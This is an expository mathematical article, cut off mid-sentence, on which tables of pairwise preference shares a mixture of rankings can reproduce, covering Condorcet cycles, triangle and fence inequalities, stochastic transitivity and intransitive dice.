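# Which patterns of pairwise preference can a mixture of rankings reproduce?

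## What does it mean for a set of rankings to reproduce pairwise percentages?

Pairwise comparison measures preferences by asking people which of two things they prefer. Psychologists use it with gambles, voting theorists with candidates, and AI developers with alternative responses from a language model. The result is a set of percentages, one for each pair. The mathematical question is whether those percentages could have come from people who each choose according to a single ranking of all the things, from best to worst.

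Pairwise percentages can look irrational even when every choice behind them is sensible. Smeulders, Regenwetter and Spieksma, in *A Non-Parametric Test of Stochastic Preferences*, give the example of two friends, Jim and Jane, who often meet for dinner. Jim names two of their three favourite restaurants and Jane picks one. Over a year, she chooses the pizzeria (a) over the sushi restaurant (b) two times out of three, sushi over the steak house (c) two times out of three, and steak over pizza two times out of three, so her majority preferences form a cycle. But Jane starts each evening at home, at the library or at the gym, with equal probability, and always chooses the closer restaurant. From nearest to farthest, the restaurants are a, b, c from home, b, c, a from the library, and c, a, b from the gym. She therefore chooses pizza over sushi from home or the gym, sushi over steak from home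 or the library, and steak over pizza from the library or the gym, which gives two times out of three for each pair.

The same three orders are well known in voting theory as the simplest example of a Condorcet cycle. When three voters hold one order each, one majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a (Monjardet, 2005, *Social choice theory and the "Centre de Mathématique Sociale"*). The cycle is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who discovered in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

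### The matching condition

An *option* is one of the n things being compared. A *pairwise table* gives the share of people, p_ij, who prefer option i to option j, for every pair of options. Nobody may abstain or declare a tie, so p_ij + p_ji = 1. A *ranking* orders all n options from best to worst, without ties. A *mixture* is a finite list of rankings with non-negative weights that sum to one, and a *component* is a ranking with positive weight in the mixture. Jane's mixture has three components, each with weight 1/3.

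If w_r stands for the weight of ranking r, a mixture matches a table when

$$p_{ij} = \sum_{r\,:\,i \text{ above } j \text{ in } r} w_r \qquad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

p_ij is the total weight of the rankings that place i above j. With three options, for instance, p_ab = w_abc + w_acb + w_cab. A table is *reproducible* if some mixture satisfies the equation for every pair. The difficulty is finding one set of weights that matches all the percentages, since any single percentage is trivial to match.

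Some tables of pairwise percentages cannot be reproduced by any set of rankings. *Matrix Rationalization via Partial Orders* (Totschnig, Vasishta and Vetta, 2024) gives the smallest example, in which 100% prefer a to b, 100% prefer b to c and 100% prefer c to a. Anyone with a ranking must disagree with at least one of those three preferences, so at least one share must be below 100%. Jane's milder cycle, in which two-thirds hold each preference, can be reproduced.

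A match shows that consistent rankings *could* have produced the percentages, but not that they did, and in general it leaves open which rankings people hold. Suppose all three pairs split evenly. Half the crowd could hold abc and the other half cba, or half could hold bca and half acb, or the crowd could spread evenly over all six rankings. People with no rankings at all, who toss a coin each time, would also produce these percentages. Many mixtures often fit the same percentages because three options allow six weights, of which five are free once the total is fixed, and there are only three independent shares to match.

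### Why reward functions add nothing new

A reward function (economists would say "utility function") gives each option a number. Without noise, the option with the higher number is preferred. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017), in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows*, state the standard result that a pattern of preferences is a ranking exactly when some assignment of numbers, no two of them equal, generates it. Only the order of the numbers matters, so a function that gives three options rewards of 3, 2 and 1 produces the same pairwise choices as one that gives them 900, 2 and −5.

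This has a useful consequence for populations. Take any probability distribution over reward functions on n options, including one that spreads over infinitely many functions, such as a distribution that draws each function's n rewards from correlated bell curves. Now sort the functions into bins according to the order in which they place the options. There are n! possible orders (n × (n−1) × … × 1), so there are at most n! bins. Give each ranking a weight equal to the probability of its bin:

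$$w_r = \Pr(\text{the rewards place the options in the order } r).$$

Within a bin, either every function ranks i above j or none does, so replacing each bin with a single ranking leaves every p_ij unchanged and turns the infinite distribution into a finite mixture of rankings. Conversely, any ranking can be turned into a reward function by giving the top option n points, the next n−1, and so on down to 1.

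If the rewards vary continuously, exact ties usually have probability zero and don't matter. If ties do occur and a fair coin settles them, we can replace each reward function that has ties with two rankings, each with half of the function's weight. One ranking breaks all the ties alphabetically, and the other breaks them in reverse alphabetical order. Every tied pair then splits evenly, as it would with the coin, and the untied pairs keep their order.

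Stoye (2018), in *Revealed Stochastic Preference*, describes a population more generally as an arbitrary distribution over "choice types", each of which makes fixed choices. Only finitely many types can be distinguished by their choices, so the set of tables these distributions can produce still has a finite description.

The collapse matters for AI training. Annotators who compare two responses from a language model often disagree, and a single noiseless reward function can agree with only one side. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) therefore studies sets of reward functions whose split over two responses should match the split among annotators, a property called pairwise calibration. An equal mixture of the annotators' own reward functions would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody observes those functions. The available data contain only partial pairwise information,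 which raises the question of whether any distribution over reward functions could produce given shares. For noiseless functions on a fixed set of options, this requirement is exactly the matching condition above. The binning argument does not work in this form for noisy functions, because the size of a reward gap can affect how often an option wins.

### One changeable person or many steady ones

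Jane is one person with three rankings, but the same equation could describe an electorate of three equal groups with one ranking each. Smeulders and colleagues point out that the two models are equivalent. The weight w_r can be either the fraction of people who hold ranking r or the probability that one person is in a state of mind described by r when asked a question. The equation also covers a population whose members each vary from day to day, because averaging their personal mixtures gives another mixture.

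The equivalence holds for the table, but not for everything a researcher could record. If Jim asked Jane about all three pairs on a single evening, her answers would always fit one ranking. If he asks about one pair per evening, her location can change between questions. Assuming her locations on the three evenings are independent, she picks a over b, b over c and c over a with probability (2/3)³ = 8/27, and the opposite cycle with probability 1/27. So a third of these three-evening records would be cyclic, although Jane never held a cyclic preference on any evening. Records that group answers by person or by evening could distinguish varied people from one person's varied moods, but a pairwise table discards that grouping.

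### The solid of reproducible tables

With three options, each table is a point in a cube with sides of length one, so all the reproducible tables can be pictured together. The point's coordinates are p_ab, p_bc and p_ca, which each lie between 0 and 1. These three numbers determine the whole table because p_ba is 1 − p_ab, and likewise for the others.

A crowd that agrees unanimously on one ranking has shares of 0 or 1 only, which puts it at a corner of the cube.

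| Ranking | p_ab | p_bc | p_ca |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a, c, b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c, a, b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Six of the cube's eight corners correspond to rankings. The other two, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), are the unanimous cycles, one in each direction.

A mixture puts a weight w_r on each of the six ranking corners, and the table it produces is their weighted average, or balance point. The tables that mixtures can produce form a solid whose corners are the six rankings. This solid is the cube with the corners (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) sliced off, each by a flat cut through that corner's three nearest neighbours. Each cut removes a sixth of the cube's volume, so two-thirds remain. The solid has eight triangular faces, like a squashed octahedron.

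Jane's table is the point (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). It lies at the centre of the first cut, the triangle with corners abc, bca and cab, so any cycle with equal shares above 2/3 would fall outside the solid. A point on a triangular side can only be an average of that triangle's three corners, and in only one way, so an equal mixture of these three rankings is the only explanation of Jane's percentages. The evenly split table, (1/2, 1/2, 1/2), is at the centre of the solid, and infinitely many mixtures reproduce it. According to *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations* (2026), which uses the same picture for three options, real preference data typically lie in the interior, so they usually have more than one explanation too.

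The construction is the same for n options, and the solid is called the *linear ordering polytope*. (A polytope generalizes polygons and flat-sided solids to any number of dimensions.) Its points are the reproducible tables on n options, and its corners are the n! rankings. Davis-Stober and colleagues begin with n(n−1) coordinates, one for each ordered pair. The n(n−1)/2 equations p_ij + p_ji = 1 make half of these coordinates redundant, so the polytope has n(n−1)/2 dimensions, one for each unordered pair.

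As the number of options grows, the solid gains dimensions and corners, but rankings make up a smaller share of the cube's corners. With five options, the solid has 10 dimensions, and 120 of the cube's 1,024 corners are rankings. With eight options, it has 28 dimensions, and 40,320 of the cube's more than 268 million corners are rankings. The solid also fills much less of the cube. When Smeulders and colleagues drew ten tables on 20 options completely at random, all ten fell outside the solid.

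### How two fields came to study the same object

Totschnig and colleagues trace the problem to the French mathematician G. Th. Guilbaud and the economist Jacob Marschak in the 1950s. Dridi (1980), *Sur les distributions binaires associées à des distributions ordinales*, lists Guilbaud's paper, on a difficulty in the theory of risk, in the 1953 proceedings of an econometrics colloquium held in Paris in May 1952. Monjardet credits a 1952 paper by Guilbaud on voting with reviving Condorcet's work, which had been almost entirely neglected, and with giving the cycle of majorities its French name, *effet Condorcet*.

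Marschak, working from consumer theory, wanted a standard of consistency that allowed choices to vary, because economic theory assumed that people choose consistently and experiments repeatedly showed that they don't. *Probabilising the consumer*, a history of the period, describes several attempts by economists in the 1950s to treat the individual consumer as probabilistic. The lasting contribution for pairwise tables was Block and Marschak's *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, circulated as a discussion paper in 1959 and published in 1960. It introduced random utility models, in which the utility of each option is a random quantity. Block and Marschak showed that in many cases these models are equivalent to drawing a ranking at random, as Doignon and Saito (2022) note in *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes*. Reducing a distribution over rewards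 to a distribution over rankings is the pairwise case of that result.

Operations researchers reached the same solid through the linear ordering problem. Placing i ahead of j scores c_ij points, and the task is to find the ranking with the highest total. The total is a linear function of the coordinates, so it reaches its maximum over the solid at some corner, and each corner is a ranking. Maximizing over the whole solid therefore yields a best ranking. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (2026) still uses this connection to study how hard it is to test a table.

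Psychologists and economists treated a point of the solid as a set of choice probabilities to explain. Operations researchers cared mostly about the solid's corners, which were candidate solutions, and its flat sides, which helped them find the best one. Fishburn (1992) brought the two lines of work together in a status report, *Induced binary probabilities and the linear ordering polytope*.

The corners are easy to list, but the flat sides have proved far harder to describe. Describing them would give a direct test of whether a table is reproducible, but Totschnig and colleagues write that researchers have sought a good characterisation for over 60 years without finding one. The problem is more tractable when people choose from larger menus as well as from pairs. *Random ordering models and flow polytopes*, by Doignon and Saito, contrasts the pairwise case with this multiple-choice model,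 for which the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne found an explicit and complete set of conditions in 1978.

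## Which preference cycles can a mixture of rankings reproduce?

A mixture of ordinary rankings can produce Jane's cycle, with its two-thirds shares, but not a cycle in which every preference is unanimous. How large the shares can be depends on how many of the cycle's steps a single ranking can match.

Suppose the cycle runs a over b, b over c, c over a. No ranking agrees with all three steps, because a would then have to be above itself. No ranking disagrees with all three either, because it would then agree with every step of the reverse cycle. So each ranking agrees with one or two steps. The rankings abc, bca and cab agree with two, and acb, bac and cba agree with one.

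In a mixture, the sum of the three shares is the average number of steps that a randomly drawn ranking agrees with. An average of ones and twos lies between 1 and 2:

$$1 \le p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \le 2.$$

The upper limit is the *triangle inequality*. The lower limit is the same inequality for the opposite circle, whose three shares add up to 3 minus this sum. The argument works for any three options in a longer list, since the positions of the others don't matter. Each set of three options gives two inequalities, so a table on five options has 20 and a table on ten has 240. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) credits the condition to Marschak (1960) and Morrison (1963).

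The name comes from another way of writing it. For the circle i over k, k over j, j over i, the inequality is p_ik + p_kj + p_ji ≤ 2. Replacing p_kj with 1 − p_jk and p_ji with 1 − p_ij gives

$$p_{ik} \le p_{ij} + p_{jk},$$

which has the same form as the rule that the direct distance between two places is never longer than a detour through a third. This version also has a direct explanation. Anyone who prefers i to k must prefer i to j or j to k (or both), because a ranking with j above i and k above j would put k above i. The people who prefer i to k therefore can't outnumber the other two groups combined.

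With three options, the two limits are the only conditions to check. Each limit cuts off one corner of the cube, where the preferences form a unanimous cycle. The removed piece is a pyramid with a base area of 1/2 and a height of 1, so its volume is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1 = 1/6, and the two cuts together leave two-thirds of the cube. The triangle inequalities remain a complete test for up to five options, but not for six or more.

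### How strong a cycle can be

The triangle inequality prevents equal shares in a cycle of three from exceeding Jane's 2/3. A cycle of 70% majorities would need rankings that agree with 2.1 steps on average, but no ranking agrees with more than two. A cycle of 60% majorities needs an average of only 1.8. A mixture can produce it by dividing 80% of the weight equally among abc, bca and cab, and the other 20% equally among acb, bac and cba. Each step then has a share of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

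Longer circles allow stronger majorities. A ranking must disagree with at least one of the k steps in a circle of k options, so the shares add up to at most k − 1, and the smallest share can't exceed (k − 1)/k. An equal mixture of k rankings reaches this limit if each ranking after the first is made by moving the previous one's top option to the bottom. With four options, these cyclic shifts are abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc. Each disagrees with a different step of the circle and agrees with the other three, so every step gets a share of 3/4. *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox* (Usiskin, 1964) gives the same general limit.

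The limit is 80% for five options and 90% for ten. A group of people who each rank the options consistently could therefore prefer each of ten options to the next by nine to one, and still prefer the last to the first by nine to one.

A cycle at the limit also determines the shares for all the other pairs. In the four-option case, every ranking in the mixture must disagree with exactly one step, so the mixture can contain only the four shifts, each with a weight of 1/4. Two of them place a above c and two place c above a, so that pair must split evenly. If 60% preferred a to c, the shares for the cycle c over d, d over a, a over c would add up to 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.1. This exceeds the limit of 2 for three options, so no mixture could reproduce the table.

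### Why a cycle is not the test

Suppose 90% of people prefer a to b, 90% prefer b to c, and 60% prefer a to c. The majorities rank a first, b second and c third, but no mixture of rankings can produce these shares. Since 40% prefer c to a, the shares around the cycle add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, and a mixture of rankings can reach at most 2.

The problem is that 60% is too small a majority. At most 10% of people disagree with a over b, and at most 10% disagree with b over c. At least 80% must therefore agree with both, and all of them rank a above c. In general,

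$$p_{ik} \ge p_{ij} + p_{jk} - 1.$$

*Transitivity of Preferences*, by Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, gives a similar example of an academic adviser choosing where to meet a student. He chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90%, and a over c 70%. He looks more consistent than Jane, but no set of starting points could explain his choices the way Jane's starting points explained hers.

A single ranking with errors could produce the 90%, 90% and 60% table exactly. Someone might always rank the options abc but choose wrongly 10% of the time between a and b, 10% of the time between b and c, and 40% of the time between a and c. The triangle inequality therefore rules out a mixture of rankings without noise, but not every model that involves a ranking.

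### Stochastic transitivity

Psychologists and economists have often tested pairwise choices with a different family of conditions, called *stochastic transitivity*. Ordinary transitivity requires anyone who prefers i to j and j to k to prefer i to k. The stochastic versions instead set a minimum for the share p_ik whenever p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2. *Weak* stochastic transitivity requires p_ik to be at least 1/2, the *moderate* version requires it to be at least the smaller of p_ij and p_jk, and the *strong* version requires it to be at least the larger. Strong transitivity implies moderate, which implies weak.

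*Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) defines the two stronger versions slightly more strictly in some cases where shares are equal. One of its examples is an experiment in which female túngara frogs chose between the calls of three males. The frogs chose B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in 69%. The table compares the 69% with the minimum each condition requires.

| Condition | Minimum for p_ik | Minimum for B over C | Does 69% pass? |
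|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle inequality | p_ij + p_jk − 1 | 47% | Yes |
| Weak transitivity | 1/2 | 50% | Yes |
| Moderate transitivity | smaller of p_ij and p_jk | 63% | Yes |
| Strong transitivity | larger of p_ij and p_jk | 84% | No |

Strong transitivity fails for many sensible populations. In an example that He and Natenzon trace to the statistician L. J. Savage, a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony, but prefers an identical bicycle with a bell to the plain one. Suppose half of a group of children rank the bicycle with the bell first, the plain bicycle second and the pony last, while the other half rank the pony first, the bicycle with the bell second and the plain bicycle last. All of them prefer the bicycle with the bell to the plain one, and half prefer the plain bicycle to the pony. Strong transitivity would require all of them to prefer the bicycle with the bell to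 the pony, but only half do.

The moderate version allows for the fact that similar options are easier to compare. He and Natenzon proved that a table satisfies their version exactly when each share is an increasing function of

$$\frac{u(i) - u(j)}{d(i,j)},$$

where u measures how good an option is and d is a distance that measures how different two options are. The two bicycles differ little in value, but they are also very close together, so the preference between them can be unanimous.

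Moderate transitivity guarantees the triangle inequality. No share exceeds 1, so p_ij + p_jk − 1 is at most the smaller of p_ij and p_jk, and moderate transitivity requires p_ik to be at least that large. The shares around the opposite circle also satisfy the inequality, because two of the three are at most 1/2 and so the sum is at most 2. But moderate transitivity doesn't guarantee that a mixture can reproduce the whole table. He and Natenzon give a moderately transitive table on six options that no mixture can reproduce.

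Neither weak transitivity nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Jane's table satisfies only the triangle inequality, and the 90%, 90% and 60% table satisfies only weak transitivity. Weak transitivity sets the higher minimum for p_ik when the first two majorities add up to less than 150%, and the triangle inequality does when they add up to more.

The cube of tables on three options shows how often the two conditions disagree. Regenwetter and colleagues' 2010 paper divides it into eight smaller cubes, according to which option has the majority in each pair. Six of these satisfy weak transitivity, and the other two contain the majority cycles, one in each direction. In the small cube for the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, each majority share falls short of 1 by between 0 and 1/2. A mixture can reproduce the table if these three shortfalls add up to at least 1, which is true in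 exactly one-sixth of the small cube. Since two-thirds of the whole cube is reproducible, subtraction gives the volumes where the two conditions agree and disagree.

| | Reproducible | Not reproducible |
|---|---|---|
| No majority cycle | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Majority cycle | 4.2% | 20.8% |

A mixture of rankings can reproduce a sixth of the tables with majority cycles and all but a sixth of the tables without them. These fractions are shares of the volume of the space of possible tables, so they would match the frequencies in real data only if all tables were equally likely.

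Regenwetter and colleagues recommend abandoning weak transitivity as a test of whether individuals have transitive preferences, partly because it treats a 51% share the same as a 99% share. They are right if the question is whether a mixture could have produced the data, since a crowd whose members each have a consistent ranking can fail the test. Weak transitivity is still a reasonable test of the narrower idea that one person has a single fixed ranking and chooses according to it more often than not.

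*Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applies both conditions to 20 language models' choices between gambles, and adds two stricter rules. Under one of these, a model that chooses a over b and b over c with probability at least 90% should also choose a over c with probability at least 90%. A mixture of rankings can break this rule. With weights of 80% on abc, 10% on bca and 10% on cab, the first two probabilities are 90% and the third is 80%. Breaking the 90% rule therefore suggests less certain choices, but not necessarily inconsistent rankings.

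### When some pairs have no data

Researchers can't always collect a share for every pair. An incomplete table is reproducible if some mixture matches all the shares it contains, or equivalently, if the gaps can be filled so that the whole table is reproducible.

When the table is complete, the triangle inequalities take care of longer circles automatically. To see why, divide the circle a, b, c, d into two triangles that share the pair a and c:

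$$p_{ab} + p_{bc} + p_{ca} \le 2, \qquad p_{ac} + p_{cd} + p_{da} \le 2.$$

Adding the inequalities for the triangles a, b, c and a, c, d and using p_ac + p_ca = 1 gives p_ab + p_bc + p_cd + p_da ≤ 3, which is the condition for the circle of four. The same method divides a circle of k options into k − 2 triangles, which share k − 3 pairs. The probabilities around all the triangles sum to at most 2(k − 2). Each shared pair contributes 1 to that sum, so the probabilities around the circle sum to at most k − 1.

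This shortcut fails if the shares for a and c and for b and d are missing, because no three options then have a complete set of shares and there is no triangle inequality to check. But if every step around the circle has a share of 80%, the total is 3.2, and no mixture can reproduce these shares. A researcher with these data has to check the four-option circle directly.

If the available pairs form a single circle of k steps, a mixture of rankings can reproduce the shares whenever they add up to at least 1 and at most k − 1. A ranking can agree with any combination of the steps except all or none of them, and averages of these combinations produce every set of shares within those limits.

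If the available pairs form no loop, a mixture of rankings can reproduce any table. We can build the mixture by deciding each pair independently, with i beating j with probability p_ij. Without a loop, the results can't contradict one another, so at least one ranking agrees with all of them. For each possible set of results, we choose one such ranking and weight it by the probability of those results, which gives a mixture that matches every share. For example, an experiment that compares nine options only with a common reference option can never provide evidence against a mixture of rankings, however many people take part.

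Even without a loop, the measured shares can limit the possible shares for an unmeasured pair. If 90% prefer a to b and 90% prefer b to c, at least 80% must prefer a to c in any mixture of rankings. Each additional comparison with a 90% share lowers this minimum by ten percentage points, so a chain of five guarantees only that at least half prefer the first option to the last.

Checking cycles one at a time can miss a contradiction when the cycles overlap. Tselentis and Baumeler (2023), in *The Möbius game and other Bell tests for relativity*, encountered this problem in physics, where the options are events and a ranking is the order in which they happen. They use inequalities that Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt studied in the 1980s for combinatorial optimisation. One inequality concerns a Möbius ladder, a network shaped like a ladder whose ends join after a half twist. Each option in it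 takes part in only three comparisons.

Tselentis and Baumeler present the inequality as a game. A referee picks one comparison at random and gives a secret bit to one of the two players involved, and the team wins if the other player names the bit. The team always wins if the player with the bit comes first in the order. Otherwise the other player has to guess and is right half the time. If the order is fixed in advance or drawn from a mixture, the team can win at most 11/12 of the time, so the shares in the ladder can average at most 5/6. That limit holds for any number of options. A single circle becomes less useful as it grows, because its limit of (k − 1)/k approaches 100% and only an almost unanimous cycle could exceed it.

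### Rankings from independent scores

Some random utility models draw each option's score independently. These models still satisfy every condition above, but independence limits cycles more tightly.

The mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła studied such cycles around 1960. According to *Meta-intransitive Systems of Independent Random Variables and Fractals* (Lebedev, 2024), they applied this work to the strength of iron bars from three factories. When two bars are tested against each other, the first factory's bars might usually break before the second's, the second's before the third's, and the third's before the first's. The best-known examples today are *intransitive dice*, which are numbered so that each die usually beats the next one around a circle.

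Trybuła (1961), in *On the paradox of three random variables*, found the limit for three independent scores. The weakest of the three majorities can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%, compared with 66.7% for an unrestricted mixture. Lebedev gives an example that reaches this limit, which works as follows with the options relabelled:

- Option a scores 3 with probability p, and 0 otherwise.
- Option b always scores 2.
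- Option c scores 1 with probability p, and 4 otherwise.

Option a beats b with probability p, and b beats c with probability p. Option a beats c only when a scores 3 and c scores 1, which happens with probability p², so c beats a with probability 1 − p². All three probabilities are equal when p = 1 − p², which gives p ≈ 0.618.

Drawing these scores independently limits how strong the cycle can be. The draws produce abc 38.2% of the time, bca and cab 23.6% each, and cba 14.6%. The first three rankings agree with two steps of the cycle, but cba agrees with only one. That ranking occurs when a scores 0 and c scores 4, and independent draws can't avoid this combination without making one of the other majorities smaller.

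Correlated draws can avoid it. For example, the possible scores can stay the same while each of the other three combinations has probability 1/3: a scores 3 and c scores 1, a scores 3 and c scores 4, or a scores 0 and c scores 1. The ranking cba then never occurs, and all three majorities rise to two-thirds.

Jane's cycle depends entirely on correlation between the restaurants' scores. If a restaurant gets 3 points when it is the nearest, 2 when it is second and 1 when it is farthest, each restaurant scores 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If the three scores were independent, the restaurants would be interchangeable, so every pair would split evenly, with ties settled by a coin toss. The cycle appears because Jane's location determines all three scores.

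Independent dice with different numbers can still reproduce the direction of Jane's cycle. Alon's *Voting paradoxes and digraphs realizations* describes a way to turn any list of k rankings into dice with k sides. The lowest numbers are used for the first ranking, the next lowest for the second, and so on. Within each ranking, higher-ranked options get larger numbers. Jane's three rankings give a the numbers 3, 4 and 8, b the numbers 2, 6 and 7, and c the numbers 1, 5 and 9. Each die beats the next in five of the nine possible rolls, so the majorities shrink from 66.7% to 55.6%.

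The gap between independent scores and unrestricted mixtures widens in longer circles. For k independent scores, the largest possible value of the weakest majority is

$$1 - \frac{1}{4\cos^2\!\left(\frac{\pi}{k+2}\right)}.$$

| Options in the circle | Limit for independent scores | Limit for any mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61.8% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 | 69.2% | 80% |
| 10 | 73.2% | 90% |
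| No limit on length | approaches 75% | approaches 100% |

Rooney (2025), in *Winning Probabilities of Balanced and Nontransitive n-tuples of Dice*, credits this formula to Bogdanov, who published it in Russian in 2010, and notes that Komisarski confirmed it geometrically in 2021. Rooney then proved that for every fraction above 1/2 up to the limit, there is a circle of dice with equally likely sides in which each die beats the next with that probability. Only circles of four such dice can reach the limit itself, because the limit is irrational for every other length. The statistician Bradley Efron invented a set of four dice in the 1960s that reaches it, with each die beating the next two times out of three.

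## Are the triangle inequalities enough?

The triangle inequalities are enough for up to five options. If every share lies between 0 and 1 and no circle of three adds up to more than 2, some mixture of rankings matches the table. With six or more options, a table can meet these conditions and still match no mixture. Reinelt (1993), in *A Note on Small Linear-Ordering Polytopes*, credits the proofs for up to five options to Dridi (1980) and Fishburn (1990).

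*Facets of the Linear Ordering Polytope* (Grötschel, Jünger and Reinelt, 1985) gives counterexamples showing that the triangle inequalities are not enough whenever there are six or more options. Marschak had conjectured that they were enough for any number of options, and Reinelt names two later papers that took the same view, by de Cani in 1969 and Bowman in 1972. Bowman also published a proof, which the counterexamples show was wrong.

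Cohen and Falmagne refuted Marschak's conjecture in a 1978 working paper, but the journal version, *Random utility representation of binary choice probabilities*, did not come out until 1990. In the meantime, Grötschel and colleagues found the same inequalities while looking for faster ways to solve the linear ordering problem. *Facets of the linear ordering polytope* (Doignon, Fiorini and Joret, 2005) describes the two discoveries as independent.

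### A counterexample with six options

Take three pairs of options: u₁ and v₁, u₂ and v₂, u₃ and v₃. Everyone prefers each v to the u's of the other two pairs. All the other comparisons split evenly, including the one between each u and its own partner. The shares preferring each u to each v are therefore:

| | over v₁ | over v₂ | over v₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| u₂ | 0% | 50% | 0% |
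| u₃ | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Every triangle inequality holds. All the shares are 0, 1/2 or 1, so the shares around a circle of three options could add up to more than 2 only if at least two of the comparisons were unanimous. Any two steps in a circle of three follow one another, so some option would have to lose one unanimous comparison and win another. No option does both, because a v beats a u in every unanimous comparison.

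If some mixture matches the table, every ranking in it must place v₁ above u₂ and v₂ above u₁, since everyone has those preferences. A ranking that also placed u₁ above v₁ and u₂ above v₂ would contain a circle: u₁ above v₁, v₁ above u₂, u₂ above v₂, and v₂ above u₁. The same argument applies to any two of the three pairs, so each ranking can place at most one u above its partner. The three shares on the diagonal can therefore add up to at most 1, but in the table they add up to 1.5.

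With only two of the pairs, a mixture can match every share among the four options. Half the crowd ranks them v₂, u₁, v₁, u₂ and the other half ranks them v₁, u₂, v₂, u₁. With the third pair added, no mixture can match all the shares, because three mutually exclusive events can't each have probability one half.

Each u can be ranked above its partner with probability one third. The rankings (v₂, v₃, u₁, v₁, u₂, u₃) and (v₃, v₂, u₁, v₁, u₃, u₂) place only u₁ above its partner. Two similar rankings put u₂ and v₂ in the middle, and two more put u₃ and v₃ there. An equal mixture of the six matches the table, except that only a third of people prefer each u to its partner.

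This simple kind of counterexample, in which each comparison is either unanimous or evenly split, needs at least six options. The triangle inequalities hold for such a table whenever the unanimous preferences are transitive. If two rankings agree with all the unanimous preferences and disagree with each other about everything else, assigning each ranking to half the crowd reproduces the table. T. Hiraguchi's 1950s work on the dimension of orders, which Dridi cites, implies that two such rankings always exist when the unanimous preferences are transitive and there are five or fewer options. That doesn't prove the general result, which also covers tables with shares such as 63% or 84%.

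Geometrically, the triangle inequalities and the limits of 0 and 1 define a solid that contains the linear ordering polytope. Grötschel and colleagues note that the rankings are the only points of this solid with whole-number coordinates. With up to five options, all of its corners are rankings, so the two solids are identical. With six options, it also has corners with coordinates of 1/2, including the table above.

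### Fence inequalities

The same argument works for any number of pairs, and it doesn't require unanimity. Suppose there are k pairs, and consider the k² comparisons that put each u over its partner and each v over every u from another pair. Grötschel and colleagues call this arrangement a *fence*. They draw the u's in one row and the v's in another, with the comparisons running between the rows like slats.

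To find the limit, we need the smallest number of these comparisons with which a ranking can disagree. Suppose a ranking places m of the u's above their partners. It then disagrees with the other k − m partner comparisons. Any two of those m pairs, i and j, also form the circle u_i, v_i, u_j, v_j, so the ranking must disagree with either v_i over u_j or v_j over u_i. There are m(m − 1)/2 ways to choose two of the m pairs, and each choice involves different comparisons. The total number of disagreements is therefore at least

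$$k - m + \frac{m(m-1)}{2}.$$

This equals k − 1 when m is 1 or 2, and it is larger for every other m. A ranking can agree with at most k² − (k − 1) of the comparisons, which gives the *fence inequality*:

$$\sum_{i} p_{u_i v_i} + \sum_{i \ne j} p_{v_i u_j} \le k^2 - k + 1.$$

With three pairs, the limit is 7. The counterexample scores 3 × 0.5 for the partner comparisons and 6 × 1 for the others, for a total of 7.5. Even if only 95% of people preferred each v to the u's from other pairs, the score would be 7.2. The violation disappears only when that share falls to 11/12 (about 91.7%).

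The table below gives the limit for larger fences and the score when each u splits evenly with its partner and the other comparisons are unanimous.

| Pairs | Options | Comparisons | Limit for a mixture | Score with even splits between partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 | 21 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 91 | 95 |

Two pairs form an ordinary circle of four, whose limit of 3 follows from the triangle inequalities. Grötschel and colleagues proved that with three or more pairs, the fence inequality is a *facet inequality*, meaning that it describes one flat side of the linear ordering polytope and doesn't follow from any combination of the other conditions. They also proved that a facet inequality remains one when more options are added. The triangle inequalities are therefore not enough whenever there are six or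 more options.

Doignon and colleagues use a shorter version of the fence inequality. Replacing each share for v_i over u_j with 1 minus the share for u_j over v_i gives

$$\sum_{i} p_{u_i v_i} - \sum_{i \ne j} p_{u_i v_j} \le 1.$$

When k items, the u's, each have a different partner, the number of u's that beat their own partners in any ranking is at most one more than the number of times a u beats another u's partner. If no u ever beats another u's partner, at most one u beats its own partner in each ranking, so the k shares of rankings in which a u beats its partner add up to at most 1. With ten pairs, these shares average at most 10%, while the triangle inequalities would allow 50%.

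The triangle inequalities do limit how far a table can exceed a fence's limit. With three pairs, let P be the sum of the three partner shares and K the sum of the other six. Any two pairs form a circle of four, whose shares add up to at most 3. Adding the inequalities for the three circles gives 2P + K ≤ 9, because each partner share belongs to two circles. Since K is also at most 6, averaging the two limits gives P + K ≤ 7.5. No table that satisfies the triangle inequalities can therefore exceed the fence's limit by more than the counterexample does.

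The excess of 0.5 averages 5.6 percentage points across the nine comparisons. For a fence with four pairs, the average is at most 6.25 points, and it is less than that for every larger fence. A researcher would therefore need fairly precise shares to detect a table that satisfies the triangle inequalities but violates a fence inequality.

### The general form of every condition

Triangle and fence inequalities follow the same recipe. They award one point for each of several comparisons and limit a table's score to the best score that any single ranking can reach. The recipe works for any points. Let c_ij be the number of points, positive or negative, for placing i above j. Every reproducible table satisfies

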